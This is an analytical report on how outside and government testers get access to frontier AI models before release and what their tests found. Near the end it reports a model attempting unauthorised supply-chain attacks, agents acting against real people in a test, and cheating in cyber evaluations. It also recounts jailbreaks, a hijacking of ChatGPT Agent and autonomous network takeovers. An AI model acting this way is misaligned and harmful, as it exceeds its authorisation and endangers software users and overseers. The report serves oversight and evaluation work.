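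Extra information is little use to a tester who has no time to read it. A developer that can't offer more time can partly compensate with deeper access to the model, because a tester who can see log-probabilities needs fewer samples. But one kind of access can't fully replace another. Even with the entire training dataset, a black-box tester would struggle to find a backdoor that might be much easier to find with access to the model's internals.

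### The three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: checkpoints, helpful-only models, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations and gradients, custom loss functions, direct access to classifiers |
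| Information | Outline of training data, system prompt, the model's tools, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Settings used when the model runs, detailed description of internal test methods | Detailed breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
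| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

A helpful-only model is part of the lowest level, so the proposal treats removing refusals as a starting point for outside testing.

AL1 gives testers more than its description suggests. The paper describes it as offering "minimal information", but AL1 includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which the paper elsewhere classes as substantial disclosure. The paper also says AL1 testers have too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, although they get 20 business days, the length it recommends elsewhere for that purpose.

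Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. OpenAI has allowed fine-tuning on custom data and shown users log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI details of how their safeguards work, including known weaknesses. These examples suggest that each part of AL2 is practical, but they come from different models and years, so they don't show that any tester has had all of it at once.

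### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers of the most powerful models can meet their safety duties under EU law. Under the Code, outside testers should have "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. The match is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice does not guarantee compliance.

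Measure 3.5 of the Code requires developers to give outside testers access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with their chains of thought, but this measure covers monitoring after a model's release. Charnock and colleagues infer that testers should probably get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. This is a reasonable argument about what a developer could manage, but it is weaker as a reading of the Code, since a developer could answer that a duty to support monitoring after release doesn't create a duty to give access before it.

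Three other parts of the Code's Appendix 3 also affect access, according to the same paper. Appendix 3.2 concerns elicitation, and the paper argues that testers may need internal information to do it properly. Appendix 3.3 requires an assessment of whether the safeguards work, including under deliberate attack. Appendix 3.4 covers the resources for testing. Where appropriate to the risk and the method, developers must provide the system prompt, training data, test sets, past results and the model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. Appendix 3.4 also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods, so some tests may be shorter.

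The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and its duties for these models have applied since August 2025. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets those duties, while other developers have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under the Act's timetable as adopted in 2024, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a developer that gave testers fewer than 20 days would not automatically face one.

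### How long testers get in practice

In 2025, outside testers, including UK AISI and Apollo Research, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses. Such testers usually can't design new tests, build software around the model or repeat a test that went wrong, so they may miss a dangerous ability that takes effort to bring out.

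SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, about three times the Sonnet 4.5 window but a quarter less than the Code's figure. OpenAI gave it access on Monday 26 October 2026, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings that Friday and a final report on 13 November. The updated launch candidates arrived only on 6 November, which left six weekdays to test versions close to the one the public would get.

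The test was useful despite the short window. SecureBio already had its benchmarks, found the missing refusals within a week, and had time to check OpenAI's correction. It might not have managed this if it had needed to design the test first. Extra time at the start wouldn't have helped with the final check, because the corrected version didn't exist yet.

UK AISI had no such second look at GPT-5.5 in April 2026. After a problem with the model's safeguards came to light, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI couldn't properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The outside testers' results are some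 evidence that the fix worked, but testers chosen by the developer are a weaker check than a government institute that had found its own way past the safeguards.

A developer can also withdraw access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic was otherwise restricting to selected US organisations. Anthropic had by then paused some outside cyber tests after an incident, but eWeek leaves open why it treated the two models differently. An external partner did test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's system card summarises the findings without naming the partner in that summary.

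### Outside testing of the newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, so a test of Mythos 5.2's abilities applies to both. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists separate system card sections on METR's capability report and UK AISI's testing. UK AISI therefore took part in testing again after being excluded from the previous version.

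OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The card covers UK AISI's alignment tests, which look at whether the model behaves as its developer intends. It also covers work by Sequitur Research, which had the model attempt simulated laboratory tasks, including changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). On 1 December, UK AISI published a separate cyber test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute disabled the cyber safeguards and tested the models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The abstract gives no testing dates, so the work may have taken place before or after release.

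The table shows what is known about each test. A detail marked "unconfirmed" may appear in the developer's system card or the tester's full report, so the label does not mean that the developer withheld it.

| Model | Outside tester | Version tested | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | METR | Mythos 5.2; safeguard settings unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
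| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Production safeguards on; biological classifiers off; no biological safeguards | 15 weekdays, with updated versions for the last six | Prompts and agent tasks, with OpenAI's advice on elicitation |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI (cyber) | Cyber safeguards disabled | Unconfirmed | Agent tasks on a cyber range; any deeper access unconfirmed |
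| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI (alignment) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Sequitur Research | Safeguard settings unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Simulated laboratory tasks; any deeper access unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The table has too many gaps to show which developer gives testers the most access. A test by a well-known institute also didn't necessarily involve a less-restricted version, since UK AISI's cyber and alignment teams may have worked with different configurations of the same model.

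The SecureBio entry is complete because SecureBio published its dates and configurations itself. Its full report also compares the assessment with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for the test. SecureBio chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance. The summary came out on 2 December, 15 days after GPT-6.2 Astra's public release, so customers, unlike OpenAI, could not use the findings before release.

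## How did government testers come to receive these versions?

Private experts tested less-restricted models before governments had institutes to do it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside specialists the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk and law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two main versions of the model, GPT-4-launch, which was the public product, and GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had minimal safety measures. GPT-4-early resembled what developers now call a helpful-only model. The experts used it and later versions with unfinished safeguards. They struggled to get useful results from the base model, which was trained only to predict text.

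The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources on its own. OpenAI gave ARC several early versions but not the final one, and ARC could not fine-tune them. ARC found these versions ineffective at the task. The final model could take in more text at once and solve some problems better, so OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require tests of that model and fine-tuning by ARC. The early versions had fewer restrictions than the released product but were also less capable, a trade-off that government testers also faced about two years later.

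### Early promises and a slow start

In 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the pace of development surprised even them. That June, Sunak announced that the three companies would give UK researchers early access to new models, Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. The government had almost nobody to use this access; Ian Hogarth, now the chair of UK AISI, writes in its *Fourth progress report* that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived that month.

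On 2 November 2023, in a session on testing at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, calls for tests both before and after release. It also gives governments a growing role in making sure outside evaluations happen. China signed the summit's broader declaration but is not among the session's participants. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, at the same summit.

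The Bletchley statement included no minimum testing period and no request that companies reduce safeguards for testers. Ministers described the outcome in firmer terms in a statement on the UK Parliament website, welcoming companies' commitments to let the institute test their frontier models before release.

By May 2024, a House of Commons committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get unreleased models, according to Computer Weekly, and had asked the government to confirm which ones it had tested. The committee's announcement, carried by WiredGov, referred to "some developers", so others may have been cooperating.

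UK AISI gave a more positive account that month. It said it had tested one frontier model before release and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies, but it named neither the model nor the companies. The test results it published at the time covered models that were already public. Both accounts could be accurate, since one developer could have given access while others withheld it.

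When testing public models, the institute had to get past the safeguards itself. Before the summit, it worked with the company Faculty AI to find out how hard this was. Basic prompting broke some safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). UK AISI later listed breaking safeguards among its methods of elicitation. A developer that removes the safeguards spares testers this work, which gets harder as safeguards improve.

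### The 2024 agreements and the first joint tests

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The announcement did not mention reduced safeguards.

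The US and UK institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a pre-release version and a limited period of access, but do not mention any reduction in safeguards. The testers also measured how well the safeguards resisted attack, so at least some had to be in place. The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release.

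The version of OpenAI's o1 that the institutes tested next lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public. The report on o1, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), doesn't explain whether OpenAI left some out to help the testers or hadn't finished them yet. The institutes did not test the safeguards this time. The model itself was unfinished. It had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

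Specialists from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, also contributed to the o1 test. They read transcripts of the model's attempts at hacking tasks and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths and weaknesses would mean for real attacks.

### Versions prepared for testers

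By September 2025, government testers had much more access than the 2024 announcement had promised. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes a range of configurations, from completely unprotected models to fully safeguarded ones. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to progressively stronger defences.

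Anthropic also provided helpful-only models, which made it easier to score harmful answers precisely. When a jailbroken model gives a vague or damaged answer, testers can compare it with the helpful-only model's answer to judge how much the safeguards still limit the jailbroken model.

OpenAI made different arrangements with each institute. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for the user. OpenAI provided helpful-only variants, prototypes of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It disabled selected safeguards so that testers could examine the others separately. It also turned off its system for banning accounts, which could have locked the testers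 out. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built new configurations in response to UK AISI's findings.

CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent and later looked for security flaws in the released product. OpenAI doesn't mention reduced safeguards when it describes this work, so it's unclear whether CAISI had less-restricted access.

This help makes a successful attack harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers would have neither the inside information nor the protection from bans. Towards the end of its work, UK AISI set off many warnings while developing a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who did the same. The tests could therefore reveal weaknesses that few criminals would have found. This is useful for repairing the safeguards, but it gives a poor estimate of how often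 they would fail in practice.

### The US arrangement

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The agreements provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

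According to NIST, developers often give CAISI less-restricted versions so that it can thoroughly assess national security risks. Evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. In classified tests, evaluators could use secret information about an adversary's methods without revealing it to people who lack clearance.

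CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how common less-restricted access is. The total may include tests of models after their release, and "frequently" could mean most of the evaluations or a sizeable minority. The announcement also doesn't specify which developers removed safeguards or which safeguards they removed.

### The UK arrangement

UK AISI also depends on voluntary cooperation. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as a secondary check, not a regulator. In February 2024, it said it could not test every released model. It chose which to test based on their estimated risk, judged by factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

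AISI reported in August 2026 that it had combined disabled classifiers with access to the open internet in its standard cyber tests. It did this to measure the most a model could do under conditions closer to those of a capable human attacker. Switching off classifiers also lets testers use the finished model instead of a less capable early copy, which was a problem with GPT-4-early and o1.

UK AISI has sometimes had access that few other governments received. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the US to get the model for safety testing, according to The New York Times. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, but that did not guarantee them access. UK AISI published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

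### What a government tester can add

A government may know which abilities its adversaries lack. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group can break into office computers but can't move from them to the systems that control a power station. A model that helps with the second step would be much more dangerous in that group's hands than one that helps with the first. A developer could measure both abilities but might not know which mattered more. UK AISI argues that state evaluators can use national security information in this way, and that detailed analysis of how harm could occur often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might cause it.

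Anthropic likewise credits government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the study of threats. Its endorsement is useful because it has its own security specialists, though it also benefits from a good relationship with the institutes. Public evidence can't show how much the secret knowledge improves the tests, because the most relevant results are likely to be secret too. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of the report. That supports using skilled outside testers, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI needed classified information to find the flaws.

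Government testers with access to several companies' models can also compare them on the same tasks under similar conditions. A company can easily remove the safeguards from its own unreleased model but usually has to test a rival's model through the public product. In July 2026, for instance, UK AISI ran seven models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on two cyber ranges.

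Even then, a comparison may not be fair. When US AISI and UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they compared it with released models, including two from OpenAI. They had adapted their testing software mainly to the Claude models, which helped them avoid underestimating the new one but could have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. They warned readers not to treat the results as a reliable ranking. Models also differ in cost, and running a cheap one more times often improves its results.

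The remaining argument for government testing is that developers and the firms they hire can have conflicts of interest. A developer loses money if a test delays a launch, and it may pay the private firms that do its outside testing. A government institute doesn't earn revenue from the model. Sunak argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic, and he sold his stake to avoid a conflict after he joined the institute.

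Governments still have their own interests. NIST lists a clear understanding of international AI competition among the purposes of CAISI's agreements, and a government that wants its country's companies to win that competition may not welcome findings that slow those companies down. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. By then, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Informal reporting doesn't prove that anyone has influenced a test, but it weakens the claim that the testers have no stake in the outcome.

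### Limited staff, secrecy and consent

UK AISI is large for a government testing body. It had about 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for the year, according to The New York Times. The British figure isn't tied to a single year, so comparing them directly would exaggerate the difference. UK AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. CAISI looked weaker by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as "tiny" and without a permanent leader.

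Limited time and staff affect what the institutes can test. In its early work, UK AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, specialists would spend another one to two weeks on the model, and a large jump in ability could justify several weeks more. This plan uses specialists where they seem most useful, but they might never examine a dangerous ability that the automated tests miss. The institute acknowledged that it didn't yet know how often this would happen. Removing safeguards makes the tests less likely to miss such an ability, but they still have to cover the right tasks.

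The institutes have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. UK AISI keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the results. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them. Publishing some findings would also help attackers. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report, the US institute published its biology results while UK AISI withheld its own.

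Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a test was any good, or whether the testers had a less-restricted version. ABC News reported that the US centre had stopped publishing its research. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised the framework for testing frontier models called for by Executive Order 14409 in August 2026, but had not published it by September. The case for secrecy is weaker for details such as which version was tested, which safeguards were removed and how long testers had access, because publishing them would reveal much less than publishing the tasks or the model's answers.

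Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily shared prototypes, internal documents and helpful-only models with testers, though the Bletchley statement required none of this. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI credits this in-depth access with making its work on safeguards possible. A developer that expected public criticism or a delayed launch might share less.

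But the developer also sets the limits of this cooperation. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's researchers have seen detailed descriptions of the safeguards but aren't told how the leading models are trained. The institute can report a problem but can't stop a release, and it has said that it isn't responsible for developers' decisions. It also can't demand access to a model that a developer withholds, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

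## What have tests with reduced safeguards found?

The strongest models of 2026 can take over a small, poorly defended company network without human help, according to UK AISI's tests. The institute's specialists have also found ways past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 within hours. Many published results leave out the safeguard settings, so it is harder to tell how much these findings depended on less-restricted versions. There is even less evidence that an outside tester's finding has stopped a release.

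### Breaking into a simulated company

UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and counts the work as pre-deployment testing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

The harder test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary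 office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial ones.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had been given access. The test networks had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that it could break into a well-protected company. The institute published its limits on how much text the model could process, but not the safeguard settings it used. If the model refused any tasks, its scores understate its ability.

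UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be partly luck.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI and CAISI each received two versions of GPT-5.5 before its April release, one representative of the launch model and one that refused fewer requests. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were about 13 and 20 percentage points, so the two ranges overlap.

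OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while UK AISI's May article reports three of ten and doesn't explain the difference. The difference could be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 20% would finish at most once in about 38% of sets of ten attempts, and at least three times in about 32%.

| Model | When UK AISI tested it | Safeguards | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
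|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Before release | Not stated | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | After the restricted launch | Not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Before release | Launch version and one with reduced refusals | 1 of 10 (later figure: 3 of 10) | Not finished |
| Kimi K3 (with CAISI) | After public launch, before the planned release of its weights | The developer's own, which did not stop the attacks | 1 of 10 | Not reported |

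CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 are less detailed. The model beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but specialists who questioned it by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI also worked with other US government partners on biology and found no broad increase in dangerous ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. That baseline was sensible because, in a comparison with the public GPT-5, a change in refusals could have looked like a change in knowledge.

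UK AISI also tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the test could no longer measure them properly. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. These figures come from narrow, self-contained tasks, and the institute had timed only a few people on the longest ones.

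#### A Chinese model for comparison

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public could already use the model, but Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The institutes disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed US models used for comparison, so that refusals would not lower their scores. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

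Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models reached that stage on an average of 20 flaws. If the institutes had tested the US models with their public filters on, Kimi K3 might have appeared to be ahead. The true gap may be larger than the published one, because the US models still had their trained refusals.

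Tests of closed models also give governments some warning of what open-weight models, which anyone can download, may soon be able to do. In a separate July study, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after UK AISI reported the first success by any model.

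That month, UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, a source of error that removing safeguards doesn't correct.

### Attacks on real software

Designers of simulated networks plant weaknesses in them. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the private testing company Irregular, instead uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on it before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

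Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws previously unknown to the software's makers. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Astra also broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. An attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser, where the sandbox is on.

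| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The overall improvement is still large, and both models attempted the same challenges.

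Astra improved much less at avoiding detection. In Irregular's smaller single-skill tests, it succeeded every time at exploiting vulnerabilities and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's ranges didn't require a model to hide, so the results there don't measure this skill.

Irregular doesn't specify the safeguard settings for these tests. The full public filters probably weren't on, since Astra had a high success rate at exploit work and the public version completes very few requests for proof-of-concept exploits. But Irregular could have used a version with its classifiers off, a helpful-only model or something in between, and each could have scored differently.

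### Finding ways past the safeguards

Testers who examine the safeguards themselves need some of them switched on. For the joint work described in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied partly protected versions of their models and, according to UK AISI, non-public tools.

CAISI found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent by combining conventional software flaws with a weakness in the AI system, and its demonstration attack worked about half the time, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). A specialist who tested only the software or only the model might have considered the flaws they found minor. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, but only after the product was public.

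OpenAI's account of UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards describes engineering fixes, changes in how the company enforced its policies, and further training for its classifiers. The company didn't publish success rates from before and after these changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

At Anthropic, government testers also had data from the classifiers, and their findings led the company to change its defences, eWeek reports. According to Anthropic, false statements in a prompt misled early classifiers, which also failed to recognise disguised requests. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards, because patching only that attack would have left similar ones working. This is the strongest example from 2025 of testers changing the design of a safeguard, though the account comes from the company that made the change.

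#### Later models

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. According to OpenAI, the institute couldn't check the final fix because the version it received had a configuration problem.

Fable 5 held up better. UK AISI jailbroke its launch version but could not reliably extract a complete attack. Another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, applied an earlier version of Fable's safeguards to the weaker Opus 4.8. After five days of repeated attempts with custom software, Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, according to SC Media. Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak from any of this work.

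The four private firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which required an attack to get past the company's restrictions and leave the model skilled enough to do harm. OpenAI's internal testers did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. One part of their automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. They could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which OpenAI says made jailbreaks easier to find. It is unclear from these results how much this access helped, because the internal team may also have had far more computing power and time than the four firms.

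### What the special access added

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra remains the clearest case of a less-restricted version exposing a problem that the public version would have hidden. The production classifiers had masked a failure in the model's refusal training.

CAISI made more routine use of a version with reduced refusals in its cyber work on GPT-5.5. Its specialists questioned the launch version and switched to the reduced-refusal one whenever they met a refusal, which let them finish lines of enquiry that would otherwise have stopped. OpenAI doesn't state in its summary how often they switched or whether any conclusion depended on it.

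Refusals can make it unclear whether a model has reached a concerning level of capability, as happened in a biology test of GPT-6 Astra. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a sign of concern. Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as correct. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers, so Astra would have reached 80% if it knew the answers to 10 of those 16. OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution.

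Removing refusals made little difference in some of OpenAI's other tests. On predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On predicting how well certain viruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45. All of these scores were well below OpenAI's thresholds for concern, which were 0.60 and 0.75 respectively for the two tests. The helpful-only results suggest that refusals did little to lower the ordinary model's scores on these tasks, which gave OpenAI more reason to trust those scores.

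Special access also matters less when the public safeguards are weak, as they were for Kimi K3.

### Have findings changed releases?

Some results have clearly affected how developers released a model, but the best-documented ones came from the developers' own tests. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities", and instead gave it to selected defenders, who have since used it to find flaws in important software. UK AISI's results are consistent with that judgement, but it is unclear whether the institute influenced it. Anthropic announced the restriction before UK AISI published anything, and neither has described what they discussed beforehand.

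OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a browser and a hardened operating system, and did not guide its research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It took 29 hours to build a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Its work on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

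OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity based on its evaluations, the first of its models to reach that level. A model with this rating can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In August, when OpenAI thought Astra might reach this level, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also planned for government agencies to test the model. At launch, it limited Astra's most advanced security uses to a small group of testers.

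Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had let Astra run up to 64 helper agents, use the web and work for more than a day, while Irregular tested it in closed environments without public internet access. The targets differed too, so the two results don't contradict each other. But if OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it would have had weaker grounds for the Critical rating. A test with reduced safeguards can still understate a model's abilities if it gives the model too little time or too few tools.

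Outside findings have more often led developers to change a model's safeguards than to change their decision to release it. After SecureBio's discovery, OpenAI replaced the faulty version of GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. OpenAI also changed GPT-5.5's safeguards in response to UK AISI's jailbreak, but released the model without the institute's confirmation that they worked. Anthropic released Fable 5 even though UK AISI had found a partial way past its safeguards. That decision could be reasonable if the remaining attacks are slow and unreliable.

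Test results can also support looser restrictions. Claude Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, but allowed it to do some vulnerability work on source code. UK AISI had run Opus 5 on its cyber ranges, but Anthropic doesn't connect this exception to that test in its summary.

Tests run after release can influence only later decisions. On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after Astra's launch, UK AISI reported that the model attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. UK AISI had given Astra difficult hacking challenges in which it seemed to have internet access by accident. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source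 Maintainers in Testing*, other AI models simulated the responses to all of Astra's actions, so it could not reach a real system. UK AISI had seen similar behaviour outside a simulation in July, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations.

#### Where publication is too thin

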